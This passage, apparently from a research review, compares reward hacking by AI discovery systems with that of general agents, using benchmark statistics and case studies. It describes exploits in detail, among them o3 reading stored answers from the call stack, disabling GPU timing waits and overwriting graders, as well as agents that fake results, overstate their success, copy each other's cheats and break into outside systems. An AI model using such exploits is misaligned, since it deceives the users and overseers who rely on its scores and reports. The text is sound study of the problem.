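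Bastounis and colleagues found smaller differences of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the theorem is proved. But mathematicians who want to reuse the written argument still have to check it.

### Does each repair only expose the next gap?

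One view is that repairs never end, because users always want some things that nobody thought to write down. KernelBench gives this view some support. Its repaired evaluator stopped every test attack, but after 14 rounds the hacker that could read the evaluator's code was still finding new exploits. Sakana AI removed one kind of memory exploit before launching the AI CUDA Engineer, but a related exploit then produced the system's most impressive speedups.

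The opposing view is that people can close the gaps in evaluators for narrow tasks well enough to make real discoveries. FunSearch's cap set, AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres and AlphaProof Nexus's nine Erdős problems are good evidence for it. A discovery requires a sound check of the one result that the user keeps, not an evaluator with no gaps. Gaps elsewhere only waste computing time, unless the search gets stuck in them.

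Each view is right about some tasks, depending mainly on whether the user can write down everything that matters and whether a test can observe it.

| Kind of task | What stays open after repair | Which view fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems and whole-number constructions | Whether the statement is the intended one | Closed well enough |
| Numerical constructions | Errors that no proof has bounded | Closed well enough, once a proof bounds the error |
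| Faster code with a shared evaluator | Untried exploits, and false gains too small to look suspicious | Between the two |
| Faster training of a fixed model | The same, plus good ideas that the rules forbid | Between the two |
| Varied computer tasks | Different gaps in each task, and outcomes that no test can observe | Each repair exposes the next gap |
| Research papers | What counts as good research | Each repair exposes the next gap |

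For the tasks in the middle, it helps to rerun the winning program on new inputs, on another machine and with a separately written test. An exploit of one evaluator is unlikely to work on a second one with different code. Sakana AI could have caught its false speedups this way before announcing them.

Closing loopholes usually means narrowing the task, which can exclude good answers as well as bad ones. Jin and colleagues ruled out new loss functions, and Georgiev and colleagues ruled out arrangements of cylinders that touch far from the centre. This trade-off is reasonable when the user mainly wants one verified improvement, but less so when the user hopes for an unfamiliar idea, because a strict evaluator may reject the idea for the same reason it rejects an exploit.

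## Do general agents game their scorers in the same ways?

General agents use many of the same exploits as discovery systems. Some of the clearest examples are in METR's June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes several exploits by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast GPU program, and the scoring code compared the program's output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched Python's call stack for the scoring code's stored answer and returned it. A GPU works in the background, so a timer has to wait for it to finish, and o3 also disabled that wait. The program therefore appeared to produce the correct answer almost instantly.

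The CloudCast program described earlier also searched the call stack, but it still had to produce a plan. o3's exploit was cruder because its program copied a finished answer.

Another o3 program resembled the AlphaEvolve candidate that gave its list a false length. The o3 program returned an object that counted as equal to anything the scorer compared it with, so every check passed. In a third case, o3 had to solve programming-contest problems, and it replaced the function that graded its solutions with one that always reported success.

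### How often o3 did this, and what it said when asked

METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed the scorer in every run. METR's main explanation is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given it the idea. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also hacked more often when they could see the code that checked them. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they ran in different supporting software, so the cause of the higher rate on RE-Bench is uncertain.

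METR probably missed some cases. It searched by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the runs. On a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first method found three cases and the second found four, with two in common. If the two methods were independent, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than the five METR found. The numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but the result is consistent with METR's view that its counts may be well below the true number.

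Many of o3's attempts to game its scorers also failed. When METR read every run in the task families where it had seen suspicious high scores, it found far more attempts than it had found from the high scores alone. In a discovery system, a failed exploit gets a low score and is hard to notice among thousands of other poor candidates, so published cases from those systems are mostly successes.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the GPU program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The question may hint that something is wrong, but the hint alone does not explain the result, because on some other tasks o3 consistently answered that its exploits were acceptable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five other leading models all took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.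 When asked afterwards, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints METR's results for the task of speeding up a model-training script, with 20 runs per prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to game the scorer |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
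| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help researchers working on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between these prompts are small enough to be due to chance. A software engineer later repeated the experiment with a public version of the task. The script had to produce nearly the same model as the original, and the obvious exploit was to copy the original model instead of training one. A language-model judge found that o3 gamed the scorer in all ten runs. Telling o3 explicitly that copying was not allowed did not change this, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to three in ten.

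A larger experiment also suggests that warnings work better than requests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. Some prompts increased cheating in four models, but each model tried each task only once per prompt, so those increases may be due to chance.

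### Thirteen models on one benchmark

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured gaming on longer tasks, such as searching server logs or building a data pipeline. A grader outside the agent's workspace recomputed the correct answers, while fixed rules searched the record of the agent's actions for six kinds of exploit:

- reading answers from files that were not part of the task
- tampering with the scoring code or its settings
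- skipping required steps, for example by forging their results
- exploiting weak output checks or a poor proxy score
- hard-coding answers to visible tests
- disrupting the evaluation, for example by crashing the grader

The 13 models, most from 2024 and 2025, had exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate for o3 was 11.8%.

In one run, o3 had to extract records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It listed the files in its workspace, found an index that the grader used, and copied the answers in two steps. The prompt did not forbid using that index, but a user who wanted a working log search would not accept the result. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and saw that it never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy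 figures.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. DeepSeek-V3 is built on the same base model but learned mainly from examples, and its exploit rate was only 0.6%. This suggests that training on scores can teach a model to game them, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0% here but 84% in Weco AI's experiments on GPU kernels, so the low rates for the Claude models do not show that they rarely game evaluators in general. Weco AI used a much broader definition of hacking, and its agents kept trying to raise a visible score.

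Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same exploits but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly, and every model's exploit rate rose. The increases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (to 1.8%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (to 1.2%) could each be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models. Agents seem more likely to take a shortcut when the honest route is long, and a discovery system may face the same choice when it runs out of legitimate improvements.

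The familiar fixes of stricter checks, protected scoring files and less access to the grader's data cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks that agents solved fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

### Weak tests in software benchmarks

SpecBench, which measures the gap between visible and hidden test results, puts general coding agents inside search loops, so it covers both kinds of system. Zhao and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code. Better tests therefore help when an agent can do the work but lacks the right feedback, and may not help when the work is too hard for it.

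In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs, for tests that accept wrong answers. A language model wrote deliberately incorrect fixes for 49 bugs and ran the project's tests on them. At least one wrong fix passed for 14 of the 49. The true share could be higher, since a stronger attacker might have written wrong fixes that passed for more of the bugs.

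Rajan then compared 134 earlier submissions to the benchmark. Their success rate was 14 percentage points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on other tasks of similar difficulty, with a reported margin of error of about 2 points. That margin is too narrow, because all 134 submissions faced the same 49 tasks. Suppose the share of submissions that solve a task has a standard deviation of 35 points from one task to the next. Random groups of 14 and 35 tasks would then typically differ by

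$$35\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{14}+\tfrac{1}{35}} \approx 11 \text{ points}.$$

Much of the 14-point gap could therefore come from which tasks were sampled. All 14 weak tasks also came from only two software projects. Even if the gap is real, it may not reflect gaming, because a weak test also passes an honest but mistaken fix.

Agents also find ready-made solutions. The US standards agency NIST describes agents that searched a project's version history and found later code with the bug already fixed. Rogero cites an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max by the coding company Cursor, in which a language model classified 63% of the successful solutions on a related benchmark as retrievals of a known fix. NIST counts such retrieval as cheating whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator intended.

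### Current models

The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest.

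The rates vary widely even among the three Google models. The low rates at the top are encouraging, given how often o3 cheated on some tasks 18 months earlier, but the two sets of tasks are too different to compare the rates directly.

Gray Swan's definition is broader than evaluator gaming. Besides tampering with a scorer, it includes crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal reports a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The 62.8% rate therefore does not mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked the scoring code in most runs.

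### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions to test whether agents learn to cheat this way. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code written specially for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

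When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Teams shared a file that showed each member's code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team members cheated when theirs omitted it.

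Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of that difference could arise because some problems are easier to cheat on than others. A better test was to plant cheats in the file and vary their number:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
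| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so how far the cheat spreads depends heavily on the model.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped others from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file also recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission, but even a rejected one shows them a method that passes the test. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread. The same question applies to any discovery system that stops an exploit from becoming a parent but leaves its code where the model can read it.

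Cheating partly carried over to new problems. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, even though nothing in the network was labelled "accepted". Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single problem.

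Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. When the cheat was already labelled "accepted" in the file, 82% still cheated after the same warning.

No honest solution to these problems could pass every test, so the rates would probably be lower on problems where one could.

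### Which exploits occur in both settings?

Most of the exploits that general agents use against a scorer have a close counterpart in discovery systems:

| Exploit | Discovery systems | General agents |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the call stack | A CloudCast program looked for the simulator | o3 found the stored answer |
| Supplying false information about the output | An AlphaEvolve candidate gave its list a false length | o3 returned an object that equalled everything |
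| Interfering with the timer | GPU kernels replaced the timing function | o3 disabled the wait for the GPU |
| Getting the answer key | AlphaEvolve's programs made the oracle reveal the function | o3 copied answers from the grader's index |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | Codex, inside a search loop, built a lookup table instead of a compiler | Vaid's agents wrote code for the faulty test |
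| Skipping work that nobody checks | AdaEvolve scheduled one transaction out of 100 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitted an empty model file |

CloudCast is another example of false information. Oved and colleagues found that its simulator took prices from the submitted plan instead of from the network CloudCast had provided, so a plan with false prices could appear to reach every destination at a fraction of the true cost. Running the program again gave the same false score, and only a comparison with the original network exposed the error.

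General agents' exploits most closely match those of discovery systems when the agent has to improve a number that code computes, as in METR's GPU task. This similarity does not show that both kinds of system use the exploits equally often. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a discovery system whose agents did not take an easy opportunity to game their evaluator. In 90 runs, 131 evaluations failed, and 120 of the error messages revealed the location of the evaluator's file. No program tried to open the file, and no agent mentioned it in its reasoning.

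Two of those runs did find an unintended way to get information out of the evaluator, using programs that failed on purpose so that the error message would carry results back to the model. One program used this to rank about 150 bin-packing rules that it had tested on data it had generated itself. Neither program obtained hidden test data, so this was closer to using the evaluator's computer for extra experiments than to gaming its score. GPT-5.6 Sol used a similar channel for a worse purpose. Rogero reports that, in METR's tests, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

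### Which appear only in general agents?

Searching for published answers is mainly a problem for general agents, which often have internet access and work on tasks that someone has already solved. A discovery system working on an open mathematical problem has no published answer to find. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answer key. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

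General agents can also mislead their users directly. The research organisation Transluce studied records of real coding sessions and found many in which an agent overstated its success or weakened the checks on its work. Rogero puts the share of severe cases at nearly 2%. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have little opportunity for this, because their users get a program and a score computed by the evaluator. The AI Scientist is an exception because it writes up its own experiments, and it has sometimes invented results.

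Many of the complaints about general agents involve no score. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents users reported in public posts. A language model labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness, such as doing more than the user asked. Nobody has verified the reports, and people tend to post about dramatic failures, so these figures are only a rough guide to what goes wrong.

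Exploits spread in discovery systems mainly because the harness picks high scorers as parents. In Vaid's experiments, agents adopted the cheat after reading about it, so no selection rule was needed.

The most serious difference is that some general agents have acted outside the test environment. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into outside systems, apparently to get the answers to their test. There appear to be no published cases of a discovery system doing this. AlphaEvolve's overlong attack prompts did crash servers, but those servers were running the model the evaluation was meant to test.

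## Do discovery systems bridge narrow testbeds and general agents?

Game-playing programs are easy to study, but they have little in common with an agent that can break into outside computer systems. Discovery systems might connect the two. They would be a useful bridge if studying gaming in discovery runs helped researchers predict or prevent it in general agents.

### Five kinds of system compared

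The game-playing programs learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts their weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* describes a well-known case from 2016 involving the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The reward was the game's score, which included points for hitting targets along the course. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players on average.

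The table compares such programs with three kinds of discovery system and with general agents. In agent-based discovery, a coding agent writes each candidate, as in Vesper, by Ishibashi and colleagues.

| | Game-playing reinforcement learning | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | Agent-based discovery | General agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the optimiser changes | Model weights | A population of short functions | A population of programs | A population of programs | Model weights, during earlier training; usually nothing during the task |
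| Freedom of action | The moves the game allows | The body of one function | Marked blocks of a codebase | Reading, editing and running files in a workspace | Files, tools and often the internet |
| Access to the scorer | Only through events in the game | The model sees almost none of it, but the evaluator runs the model's code | Cannot edit it, can sometimes read it | Can often read it, and can edit it unless the harness prevents this | Anything from none to full write access |
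| Independent check of the true objective | Easy if the aim is to win | Exact for problems such as cap sets | Exact for many constructions | Exact for some tasks, weak for research papers | Hidden tests for some tasks, human judgment for others |
| Knowledge of what the user meant | None beyond the reward | Very little | A problem statement in plain language | A task description and the surrounding files | Instructions, conversation and broad knowledge of what people want |

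Freedom of action and knowledge of the user's intentions both increase from left to right, so a difference in gaming between two columns could come from either. This makes it hard to learn much from comparing them.

In the first row, game-playing programs are closer to general agents than FunSearch is, because reinforcement learning stores what they learn in their weights, where it can affect later tasks. FunSearch leaves its language model unchanged. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model to score highly under simulated regulations, such as an airline's ticket rules. Training on real regulations also helped the model find loopholes in invented ones it had never seen. The best version found over 15 percentage points more of these loopholes than a model trained directly on the invented rules.

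Access to the evaluator depends more on the setup than on the kind of system. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), a coding agent could edit only one file, and the harness checked a fingerprint of the evaluator at every iteration. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a model write access to its evaluator so they could watch reward hacking develop. They add that production coding systems are not typically set up this way.

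A system may know what the user meant and still not act on it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent whose developers told it why each metric mattered to the people who would use the result. This and two other steps reduced the agent's fixation on the main metric, but it never questioned that metric. The developers had not given it the power to change the evaluation criteria, so this is little evidence of whether it could have spotted a problem.

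### The case for a bridge

Discovery systems increasingly run on the same models as general agents. Vesper uses OpenAI's ordinary Codex models, and *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes using Codex and Claude Code as discovery loops on recordings of Quran recitation. The researchers disclosed which data they had held out and published the full history of every experiment. Because a general agent writes the candidates in these systems, any evaluator gaming is evidence about general agents, without a further argument that a simpler program resembles one.

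Runs are also fairly cheap to repeat. Vesper matched AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result after spending about $38 on model fees. A full run cost about $391 with the stronger model and $42 with the weaker one, and took 4 to 20 hours with up to four agents in parallel. Thirty full runs with the stronger model would cost about $11,700, which a research group could afford, and would give much firmer results than the two runs per setting that Ishibashi and colleagues had.

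Many discovery tasks also have an exact check of the true objective. A program can confirm that 26 circles fit in a square without overlapping and add up their radii, regardless of what the candidate reports. Agents working on games offer a similar advantage. *Compiled Agency* (2026) has coding agents write programs that play games, including StarCraft II and Civilization, and scores the finished programs on hidden exams.

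*Build, Don't Play* (2026) shows how useful such checks can be. Its research agents built a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online strategy game. Letting the program search through copies of the current game seemed to raise its rate of first-place finishes by 23.6 percentage points. But each copy included the state of the random-number generator, so the search revealed what would happen next in the real game. The gain disappeared with fresh random numbers.

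Even a live test can be hard to interpret. A later version of the program raised the first-place rate on the developers' exam from 12.8% to 24.2%, but its rating against real opponents fell from 8,968 to 7,658 over 32 games. The software connecting it to the game had failed in 18 of those games. The developers also found a weakness in its early and middle game play that had not shown up on the exam.

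Finally, discovery systems can produce results better than anything people have found. Vesper's best packing scored 2.63599, while the best human result scored 2.6340. This matters because people will increasingly have to supervise agents on work they could not do themselves, where a breakthrough and an exploit can look alike at first. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake. Discovery tasks let researchers study how well a supervisor distinguishes breakthroughs from exploits, because an exact check can later show whether the supervisor was right.

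Some of these sources support parts of the case for a bridge, but none supports all of it. Bäuerle and colleagues argue that software engineering increasingly resembles what they saw among mathematicians using AlphaEvolve. Developers also revise their tests and instructions as they discover what they want, and spend more of their time checking an agent's output.

### Do different optimisers find the same exploits?

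A bridge also requires that gaming does not depend too much on the optimisation method. In *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected 26 cases from across machine learning and concluded that reward hacking is not specific to any one algorithm.

Some of the evidence comes from simulated bodies. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move quickly, and some grew into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks in another physics simulation. In a second pair of cases, an evolutionary method made a six-legged robot walk upside down without using its feet, and a humanoid trained by reinforcement learning moved along on its hips. The second pair is weaker evidence because the humanoid's training also used evolutionary search from the same family as the six-legged robot's.

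FunSearch provides a closer comparison with general agents. Its original paper reports no gaming, but Alexander Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues about several cases. Candidate programs changed their input arguments or global variables, guessed the names of library functions, and returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. FunSearch also found where the evaluator kept the correct answer in memory and altered that answer to make the task easier. This evaluator tampering closely resembles how OpenAI's o3 searched the call stack for a stored answer.

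The resemblance between FunSearch and o3 is striking because the two systems were so different. Novikov describes FunSearch's models as very simple and attributes its creativity to hill climbing, the repeated selection of small improvements, whereas o3 could reason about the scoring code. Novikov does not say how many times FunSearch gamed its evaluator or on which problems, so its rate of gaming is unknown.

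Dharna and colleagues also argue that more capable search can expose loopholes that earlier methods missed. Their example is a task in the dungeon game NetHack, where an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. *Motif* (2023) describes how researchers asked a language model, Llama 2, to compare pairs of game messages and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent received this extra reward for apparent progress, in addition to the task's own reward for reaching the Oracle.

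The agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts according to *Motif*, or 40% according to *AI Finds A Way*, but it almost never left the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then killed and ate it. This made the agent hallucinate, so other monsters appeared to it as different characters. It stayed near them without attacking until one looked like the Oracle. This exploited a loophole in the task's scoring code, which recorded a success because it checked only what the nearby character looked like.

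An agent trained only on the task's reward never found this trick. *AI Finds A Way* reports the researchers' guess that the language model's guidance made the search more powerful and led it to rarer parts of the game. This is plausible, because an agent must survive for a long time to use the trick. But earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations, so they had missed the intended solution as well as the trick.

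The power of the search alone also did not determine which solution the agent found. When the researchers reworded Llama 2's instructions with little change in meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. *Motif* calls the original failure "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour alone but the combination did not. This could matter for discovery systems that add a language model's preferences to an exact score, although *Motif* did not test any.

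The cases in *AI Finds A Way* show that exploits can recur, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were surprising, and nobody counted the searches in which nothing odd happened.

Liu and colleagues ran a more systematic test by giving several search methods the same rules and number of attempts. For 32 real regulations, they removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes and checked how many of those loopholes each method rediscovered. They also planted loopholes in 20 invented regulations, which they rewrote to take place in fictional worlds. They showed the model the rules and how strategies would be scored, but didn't tell it to look for loopholes.

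| Search method | Known loopholes found in real rules | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent samples, no feedback | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with a growing list of closed loopholes | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Every method found a large share of the loopholes, and none was best throughout. On the real rules, reinforcement learning found 61% of the loopholes and independent sampling found 54%, so they must have found at least 15% in common. The true overlap is probably larger.

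All four methods used the same language model, so the similarity may come from the model rather than the rules. Its training data may have included descriptions of the real loopholes. The results on planted loopholes reduce this concern, but a language model helped to invent those rules too. Liu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with four other models, which found 46–52% of the real loopholes.

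### The case against a bridge

A population's hack rate does not measure a model's disposition to write an exploit without an earlier one to build on. Suppose one model does this once in 1,000 candidates and another once in 10,000. If an exploit spreads until every parent contains it, and nine in ten children keep it, the hack rate among new candidates will be 90% with either model.

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process, such as an evolutionary search, can try many options, and only the final output matters, whereas a control process, such as a guided missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts. Discovery systems work by selection, so they can discard 999 bad candidates without harm. A general agent is closer to a control process and may have no second attempt if it deletes the wrong database.

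Researchers can partly answer this objection by using the database's record of parents to count only the exploits that appear in candidates with no exploit among their ancestors. If 20 runs each take 1,000 such candidates on average to produce their first exploit, the model's rate is about 20 in 20,000, or 0.1%. This rate still applies to only one kind of prompt, because the prompt contains programs that the search has selected. In one of Vaid's experiments, no agents cheated when the shared file was empty, but 14% did after seeing six teammates fail honestly. A discovery system that includes low-scoring programs in its prompts might have a similar effect.

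A general agent's behaviour is also partly the result of selection, although the scores and tasks that shaped it are often unknown. Demski points out that people often design effective controllers by searching for them, and reinforcement learning on scored tasks is one such search. Users select further when they run an agent several times and keep the attempt that passes the tests.

A model may also treat a prompt to maximise a score as permission for behaviour that the user would forbid. The default prompt in the study of KV cache programs, for example, did not mention the locked code. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model often refused when they asked it directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when they asked it to maximise a score under the same rules. Vaid similarly found that one sentence about acceptance greatly increased cheating.

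Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a classifier trained on its internal activity. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents averaged 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so it is unclear how much the label contributed.

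The best reply to this objection is that researchers can test it by changing the prompt. METR did this with o3 and found that telling it not to cheat made little difference, so a missing prohibition cannot explain its gaming. General agents also receive vague requests, such as to make all the tests pass, so implied permission is a problem in both settings. That problem is a reason to test discovery systems with several prompts, not to ignore them.

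Few discovery tasks involve a person whom the system could mislead. The AI Scientist's papers are an exception, and the AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied is a partial exception. The interface shows short AI-written summaries of programs. The mathematicians used these to decide which programs to inspect, so a misleading summary could have hidden an exploit.

Selection can also produce behaviour that looks deceptive without any intent to deceive. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment with self-copying computer programs in which researchers tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. In another experiment, people judged whether a robot had grasped an object, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera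 and the object. These cases show that an optimiser can defeat human oversight, but they reveal little about when a language model will knowingly give a user a false account, so the objection is largely right about concealment.

The last objection is that researchers can now study general agents directly, as METR, Gray Swan and Vaid have done. There is little reason to infer an agent's behaviour from AlphaEvolve when a laboratory can put the agent in a realistic workplace. This is a good argument against using discovery systems as substitutes for general agents, and it has become stronger as tests of those agents have improved.

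Direct tests also have a weakness, because models can recognise them, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently in real use. *AI Finds A Way* gives an early example from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus found a sentence about pizza toppings in a set of unrelated documents and remarked that someone might have put it there to test its attention. A discovery run can avoid some of this problem because it is often real work for a user who wants the result. The advantage is smaller on circle packing, which so many studies have used that a model could easily recognise it as a benchmark.

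Agent-based discovery systems are also better seen as controlled settings for studying general agents than as simpler stand-ins for them. An experiment with Codex inside Vesper, for example, tests a general agent directly, in a setting where researchers can measure the true result and inspect every failed attempt. This view of them is an inference from the studies above, and it applies less well to FunSearch, whose model had few of the abilities that make general agents worrying.

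### What may transfer and what may not

Among findings about discovery systems, the kinds of loophole are the most likely to apply to general agents. FunSearch, CloudCast and o3 all used Python's openness to reach information outside their task, and the same weaknesses exist wherever an evaluator runs untrusted code. Researchers who find an exploit in a discovery run can therefore use it to test the evaluators of general agents. These tests will still miss exploits that need the internet or another person.

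Search pressure probably affects general agents in the same direction as discovery systems, but not by the same amount. The agents in *Build, Don't Play* saved many versions of their program, and the best one seemed to have gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds used to choose it. On new seeds, it was 0.7 points worse. Running a general agent many times and keeping the highest scorer should also overstate its performance to some extent, depending on the number of attempts and the quality of the test.

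Liu and colleagues also found that sustained pressure can make exploits harder to recognise. Their system added a new rule each time the model found a loophole. Over 100 rounds, later strategies often repeated the same basic trick, reworded to comply with the new rules. Making the penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. If general agents behave similarly, a rule that prohibits one version of an exploit may only delay the next.

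Defences that limit access should transfer fairly well, because they work regardless of what produced the candidate. Thaman found that stricter checks and protected scoring files sharply reduced gaming by general agents, much as locking the evaluator did in smaller machine-learning workspaces. However, such limits may interfere more with an agent's work outside discovery. An agent improving a radio network's power settings can work with one editable file, whereas an agent maintaining a company's software may need access to hundreds, including the tests. Exact mathematical checks also will not help with tasks that have no exact answer.

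Gaming rates do not transfer from one setting to another, because they depend heavily on the evaluator, the prompt and the population. In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve published scientific models using the original code and data, and severe gaming occurred in five of 12 tasks. Some agents reported results on only a favourable part of the test data, and others changed the evaluation script. The researchers blame the materials as well as the agents, because scientific codebases often lack clear definitions of the metric or a fixed division between training and test data. If the materials had included both, the same agents might have gamed far fewer tasks.

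The same study notes that these failures need not involve malicious intent, so a motive found in one kind of system also can't be assumed in the other. An agent that reports the wrong subset may be inflating its score, or it may have misunderstood a poorly documented test. FunSearch altered a stored answer using a model that knew very little about the task, so the same act by o3 does not by itself prove that o3 planned it. o3's reasoning and its answers to METR's questions are better evidence of intent, and FunSearch has no equivalent.

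Findings about concealment are the least likely to transfer to general agents. Most discovery runs give the model nobody to report to, so a model that never disguised an exploit in thousands of runs might still mislead a user about a failed task.
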